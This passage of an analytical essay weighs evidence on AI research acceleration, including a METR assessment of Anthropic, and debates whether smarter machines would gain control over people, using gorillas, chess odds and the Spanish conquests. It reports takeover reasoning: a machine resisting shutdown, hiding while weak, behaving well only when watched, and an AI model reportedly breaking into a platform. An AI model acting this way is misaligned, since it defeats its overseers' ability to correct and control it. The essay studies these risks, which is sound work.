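The record of AI capability is more informative. Developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and many of the intermediate ones had paying users. No single step has been like the one from a chimpanzee to an engineer. This is closer to what Christiano and Pope expected. Yudkowsky can reply that developers have not yet found a design that generalises as widely as the human brain, but he could say the same of any smooth record, however long.

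Sudden gains on a single test are weak evidence against a smooth trend, because a model's score rises fastest when its capability is close to the difficulty of the test. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model whose capability rose by the same amount every month could also have gone from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath in fourteen months, scoring 26% after four months, 70% after eight and 94% after twelve.

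Ngo's doubt about overlooked changes also has some support. Researchers had been using reinforcement learning for decades, but companies first released models trained with it to reason at length in 2024. Epoch AI's index then rose more than twice as fast as it had for models without reasoning. This fairly simple change made a large difference, but it brought faster progress over several generations of models rather than one enormous step.

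### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a possible acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

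METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of earlier progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* illustrates what two years at the old rate brought. In late 2023 Claude could neither look at a photo nor search the internet. By late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app.

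METR was confident that the growth of computing power for training had not sped up enough to explain the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about this estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI still mainly assisted human researchers. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model raised their own productivity about twelvefold. METR considered this very weak evidence because they had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

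Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes would risk showing other developers how to go faster. Readers can examine the published scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

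The restriction to well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success, such as a program that must pass a set of checks, also matters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate progress on ordinary work, which is messier. He cites evidence from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index counts somewhat against him, although the index uses freelance projects, and a client's brief still specifies what to deliver. METR itself thought the index might overstate the acceleration for this reason, but might understate it if some growth rates had recently risen again.

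### Acceleration and jumps

An acceleration is an increase in how fast something grows, while a jump is a large change in its level within a very short time. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some index. They will gain 30 points over the next year if the rate doubles, or if they jump by 15 points one afternoon and otherwise improve at the old rate. The total for that year therefore cannot distinguish an acceleration from a jump, and one has to look at the models released during the year. After two years, the total gains would be 60 points with the acceleration and 45 with the jump.

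There are few such models. METR's estimate includes three unreleased ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate, without METR's newest data, was 1.7 instead of 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but does not fit a jump alone. This exercise was informal and used a few points, but it shows that the same scores may contain both a jump and a steeper slope.

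A jump of this kind can have an ordinary cause. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that Anthropic may have trained a model that was unusually large for the company. If so, its progress might later slow back down. METR's finding about computing power makes a larger model a poor explanation for a whole year of faster growth, though it could still explain one step within that year.

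Even a tripling of the old rate would be modest next to the human precedent. In Hanson's growth modes, the doubling time fell about 150-fold between the growth of animal brains and the growth of the hunting economy. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but nothing in METR's results approaches that scale.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments begun in 2024, offers another explanation for the steeper slope. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has had one such speedup, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because AI agents were not yet good enough.

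This is a plausible account of how Anthropic's acceleration began, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the acceleration has lasted. If reasoning training is the whole explanation, Anthropic's progress should stay near its new rate or slow down as that method runs out of easy gains. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising, because each better model should help build the next one sooner. Another year of scores would test these explanations much better than the present scores do.

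The rise of humans gives little help in choosing between these explanations, because human ancestors never redesigned their own brains. Yudkowsky similarly says that people have no experience of recursive self-improvement, since they cannot read their own source code or run experiments on copies of themselves. If AI research does produce a jump, the cause will be a feedback loop that human evolution lacked.

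### Whether ideas run out

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a loop of AI self-improvement would meet diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. His best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

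Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. Linear gains can still be large, depending on the scale. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings would take about a thousand times the computing power, but they would add 700 points, enough for the new program to almost never lose to the old one.

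The 2026 data contain signs of diminishing returns as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research work Anthropic would need to double its overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power for training, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model:

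rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Without more computing power, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate for the present to about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because her figure depends on the assumed square root and theirs came from a casual poll.

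If Cotra is roughly right, doubling the pace of progress took ten times the research labour. Thorstad's premise that progress gets harder therefore holds inside Anthropic, but progress still sped up because AI supplied the extra labour. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns meant that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

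Even with diminishing returns, the loop can speed up or die out, depending on whether the AI systems' capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research needed. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each doubling makes the next one require twice as much research. If each doubling also triples the amount of research the AI systems can do, the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If each doubling increases that amount by only half, they take 16, 21 and 28 months. Bloom's figures imply that the difficulty of improving chips rose fairly gently. The number of researchers needed grew 18-fold over 40 years, or about 20 doublings, which is roughly 15% more researchers for each doubling. Nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at a similar rate, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip is not the same as doubling intelligence.

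Evidence from one year at one company cannot refute a claim about what happens over many doublings. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result. Outsiders cannot easily improve on that judgement because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes.

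## Whether greater intelligence brings control over others

Machines could overtake people at research, suddenly or over decades, without gaining power over them. According to the control claim, they would gain that power, because the more intelligent party decides the fate of the less intelligent one. The best-known argument for this claim is Russell's gorilla problem.

### The gorilla problem

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage of *Human Compatible* in which Russell introduces the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Russell writes that humans control their surroundings and other species because of their intelligence, so the thought of something more intelligent, whether a robot or an alien, makes people queasy. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern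 gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Russell thinks gorillas would tell us, if they could, that they view the result very negatively, since their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

Russell has often leaned towards the view that greater intelligence brings control over others. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said nobody had even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he complains that sceptics have never explained why superintelligent machines would necessarily stay under human control. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that they would, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that people will lose control. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control'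 Transition* that Russell has since said people might coexist with such machines indefinitely if developers built in safety from the beginning.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla analogy depicts helplessness without identifying which abilities would make people helpless. Anyone using the analogy would have to explain what the machine can do and how this gives it power over people who may oppose it. At least four conditions must hold before a more intelligent machine decides what happens to people. It must be better than people at the things that matter in a conflict. It must have some means of acting, such as money, machinery or people who follow its instructions. It must have a goal that people would try to block, and it must achieve that goal despite their opposition.

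Russell has an argument for the third step that doesn't involve gorillas. Being switched off would stop a machine from achieving almost any objective, so the machine has a reason to prevent it. For the fourth step he relies on a comparison with games. He writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. But the sides in a conflict between people and a machine probably would not start out equal, as players do on an empty Go board.

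### Leopards, gnats and geniuses

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, objects that humans and chimpanzees are only one example. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the leopards and are sometimes killed by them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the others or wipes out those that threaten it.

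Katja Grace observes in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that elephants have not in any sense won out over gnats. She also doubts that intelligence explains the great differences in power between people. By her figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, and she notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

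Defenders of the control claim can reply that a large gap in intelligence may bring control even if a small one does not. The cleverest person is only somewhat cleverer than many of the billions who could combine against her. Chimpanzees may also fall below the level of intelligence at which being cleverer than leopards would give them control. One commenter on the post suggests that intelligence becomes much more useful once a species can make better weapons than other animals are born with. A slightly cleverer chimpanzee still has to fight a leopard with its hands and teeth, but a person who can throw a spear twenty metres may never come within its reach.

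This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from "the more intelligent party wins" to "the party on the far side of a threshold wins", which requires showing that a machine would cross another threshold. The post's author thinks one might, but sees no reason to be 90% confident. The commenters' best candidates for such a threshold are copying and speed. One commenter imagines waking for a single day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by events after a few such days. People would be in that position in a world full of machines that thought about thirty times as fast as they did.

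Another commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technology began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. Chapman probably puts the change too late, since hunters with stone-tipped weapons seem to have helped wipe out many large animals in the Americas long before anyone farmed there. But those weapons were also products of cumulative culture. If shared techniques made humans more powerful than other animals, a machine that starts with the whole human record already has that advantage, but so do the people who would oppose it.

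Many conflicts also differ from chess and Go because both sides lose by fighting. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied such conflicts in 1973 with a game called Hawk–Dove. Suppose two stags compete for food worth 4 points, and a serious injury costs 10. A hawk always fights, and a dove always backs down from a fight. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of getting the food or being injured, which averages −3 points. A hawk that meets a dove gets all 4 points, and two doves share the food and get 2 each. When 40% of the stags are hawks, both types average 1.2 points, so neither becomes more common.

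A less intelligent party can even win such a contest. In the related game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat a more intelligent driver who can still swerve. People could therefore resist a more intelligent machine if they could make conflict damaging enough for it, for example by committing themselves to cutting its power. Gorillas can't make a comparable threat against a logging company. But the machine could also commit itself first, and people would need to know that the contest had begun.

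### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened out differences in skill with handicaps, or odds, in which the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The results show how large a shortage of resources a given advantage in skill can make up for.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested whether extra pieces could make up for weaker play against the program Stockfish. titotal is rated about 1,100 and Stockfish about 3,549, so the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million on equal terms. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal's first win took some 30 more games. Robert Miles had compared fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a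 grandmaster, and argued that the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal answers that the amateur can win with an extra queen, and that for any intelligence, some lead in resources is too large to overcome.

Stockfish was an easy opponent for this purpose because it chooses moves as if the other player could calculate as well as it does. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and several people working independently of its main project have since trained versions for games with missing pieces. These versions keep the position complicated until people make mistakes. In March 2024 the ordinary program gave the grandmaster David Navara a knight and lost 7–3 (VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*). A specialised version did much better later that year, beating the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same odds with 14 wins, two draws and two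 losses (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). Awonder Liang then won one game, drew seven and lost six (Leela Chess Zero, 2025).

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, gave a tally in the forum discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. By April 2025, grandmasters ranked in the world's top fifty had played about 180 fast games with an extra knight, drawing about 15% and winning none. The table shows some results against the specialised versions.

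| Missing from Leela's side | Pace | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fast | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Slow | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Lost 4.5–3.5 |
| Rook | Fast | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Slow | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Queen, in return for one knight | Fast | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 20–14 |

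The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported Nakamura's heavy defeat, and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that Nakamura also lost with an extra rook, which surprised him. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in his challenge, although several other grandmasters and nine international masters tried.

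Extra time helped the humans by about 600 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the rook-odds program performed like a player rated 2,909 in games with three minutes a side and two extra seconds per move, but like one rated 2,321 when people had 90 minutes and 30 extra seconds per move. Even then, people had to play almost perfectly to win, and nobody who won in Jerusalem scored below 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy. Kaufman estimates that a slow match would be even for a player rated about 2,400 with an extra rook or 2,600 with an extra knight.

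These results support titotal's general point, since a weaker player with a large enough lead does beat a stronger one. They also show that it is hard to predict how large the lead must be. The amateur beat Stockfish easily with an extra queen, but against the version of Leela trained for queen odds, a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even in fast games. The fast pace explains some of that difference, and the rest comes from training the program to exploit human weaknesses.

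A lead in resources also helps a weak player less than a strong one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. People's lead over a machine in power stations, soldiers and money would likewise help them little if they did not use it competently.

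Chess leaves out much of what could decide a real conflict. Both players know they are playing and can see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece or persuade an opponent's piece to switch sides. titotal accepts that secrets, technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But a machine caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity and computers. A commenter replies that people would have to outwit the machine to catch it early, because a hostile machine would avoid revealing itself while it was weak.

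### The Spanish conquests

Small groups have also taken control of much larger ones without being more intelligent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that these men had a tiny share of the world's resources, and that their technology and cunning were better than their opponents' but not enormously better. He concludes that an AI might not need a huge lead to take over in favourable circumstances.

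Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stress that disease and divisions among the native peoples, as well as steel weapons, helped small Spanish forces defeat the Aztecs and Incas. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then swept through the city and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, most of his army was made up of tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous ruler, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Even so, an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

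These causes are hard to separate, but comparing the cases helps. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese, so Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca without help from a new epidemic, but he won only ports and no inland empire. Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in close fighting, but they did not prevent Cortés's defeat in 1520, when he had fewer allies and smallpox had not yet weakened the city. Planning mattered most in Peru, where Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting and ambushed him. Unlike Atahualpa, Pizarro knew that Cortés had earlier seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in much the same way.

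Kokotajlo also chose his examples knowing that they had succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have reached Mexico. A fair estimate of how often a small party takes over would have to include failed expeditions like his.

The conquests show that a small party can gain control quickly, which makes the danger from machines more credible. But the conquerors had the same kind of brain as the conquered, so the cases do not show that intelligence brings control. They suggest that a machine no more intelligent than a person could be dangerous if it had better information and willing allies. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join Cortés, since they wanted to defeat an old enemy, but they ended up under Spanish rule together with that enemy. A government that gave a machine command of its weapons to beat a rival might make the same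 mistake.

### From intelligence to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that debates about superintelligence should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Vinding, they note that human power has grown enormously through knowledge and tools while human biology has hardly changed. They therefore treat an AI system's capability and its power as things that can increase separately. For example, a model that could run a power grid better than any engineer does not control one until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do a good deal to prevent AI systems from gaining power, even if they can't prevent them from becoming more capable.

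Defenders of the control claim will answer that a sufficiently capable system could connect itself. Gardels reports that an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Access to a computer system is a form of power, and here the model's capability was enough to get it. But breaking into a platform gives an intruder much less power than controlling a country, and each further step needs its own explanation. The distinction is therefore more useful for working out what a machine would have to obtain than for assuring people that it could not obtain it.

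How much faster could a more intelligent machine make the discoveries it needed? Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model. An agent chooses one hypothesis at a time and tests it. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful. Intelligence raises β but does nothing to shorten a test. The chance of choosing a useful hypothesis is:

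π(β) = β + (1 − β) × *r*

The more intelligent agent's advantage in speed is its π divided by the other agent's. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are useful, π is 55% for the ordinary agent and 95% for the superintelligent one, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is useful, the values are 19% and 91%, and it is 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of nine (0.9 / 0.1).

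In Luuk's simulations, where agents had to work through a series of linked discoveries, advantages ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. In one setting with quick tests, requiring outside permission for ten of the steps cut the advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Slow tests held back even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis, which needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick but 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

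The limit of nine comes from the values chosen for β, which nobody has measured. If an ordinary agent had a β of 0.001, the limit would be 900. The model also has each agent run one test at a time, although a thousand copies of a machine could run a thousand tests at once where equipment allows. It does not let a more intelligent agent design a quicker test or learn by reasoning alone. Luuk accepts that the model is not an empirical description of real AI systems, and that it omits competition between agents and the reuse of earlier results.

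Even a ninefold advantage could be decisive in a race, since one side could do in a year the research that would take the other nine. The model gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could transform biology or engineering in a few days, but it is little help in predicting who would win a ten-year contest.

### What changes when humans build the machine

Gorillas had no part in designing humans. Campanella (2024) notes that their ancestors gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance. Humans, by contrast, decide what to train a machine on and what it may do, and they can test thousands of copies before giving any of them a real task. They can also monitor a newer model with an older one they trust. If gorillas had been able to raise the first humans in an enclosure, read some of their thoughts and start again whenever they disliked the result, gorillas might be in a very different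 position today.

This is the most important difference between the two cases. It gives people a chance to prepare, which gorillas never had, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only while it was being watched. The designers also compete with one another, so a company that spends longer preparing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Russell told the podcast of Gardels's magazine that the heads of AI companies feel unable to stop unless everyone stops, and that most people he talks to think less time remains before a loss of control than it would take to solve the problem.

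Some differences favour the machine. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that copying a trained model could take only minutes. The copies need not age or retire, and they would run faster on a faster computer. Early humans had none of these advantages when they began to compete with other apes.

People are also handing over control voluntarily. Humans had to take forest from gorillas, but a company's owner can simply ask an AI agent to manage the accounts. Each decision like this may be sensible, because the agent does the work well and the owner can still dismiss it. After enough of them, dismissing the agents could mean shutting down the company. By then, some of the restraints that work on firms and states, such as refusing to supply them, would be much weaker. Machines could gain control this way without a contest and without being far more intelligent than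 people.

### Whether humans would fare as chimpanzees do

Some people think the comparison also shows how a machine would treat humans if it did gain control. *Are We Their Chimps?*, an online post, predicts that a superintelligence would see humans as its precursors and identify with them, as people identify to some extent with chimpanzees. Together with an instinct for self-preservation, that identification would lead it to protect them. The post adds that developers would still have to work for this outcome.

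Commenters reply that chimpanzees have few rights and that people readily trade their welfare for other things. The author mentions the primatologist Jane Goodall, who spent decades speaking up for chimpanzees. One commenter doubts that her unusual intelligence led her to do so, since leading mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. All non-human great apes are endangered or critically endangered, even though people spent over a billion dollars on protecting orangutans between 2000 and 2019. If a machine treated humans as humans have treated apes, a few people might live in well-funded reserves while the population as a whole declined.

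Neither side can infer much about a machine from how humans treat animals. Humans pamper dogs, farm pigs and poison rats, and differences in intelligence don't explain why, since pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs. Human feelings about animals come from an evolutionary history of raising children, living in groups and eating meat. A machine has no such history. It may have learned a lot about kindness and cruelty from human writing, but whether it acts on either depends on its training.

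The apes' situation shows that a powerful species can do great harm without hostility. Most people who buy timber or minerals from gorillas' forests have nothing against gorillas. It also shows that a weaker species' fate can improve when the stronger one wants it to, even if the gap in intelligence stays the same. Mountain gorillas numbered only several hundred in the 1980s, and after decades of protection there were more than 1,000 by 2018.
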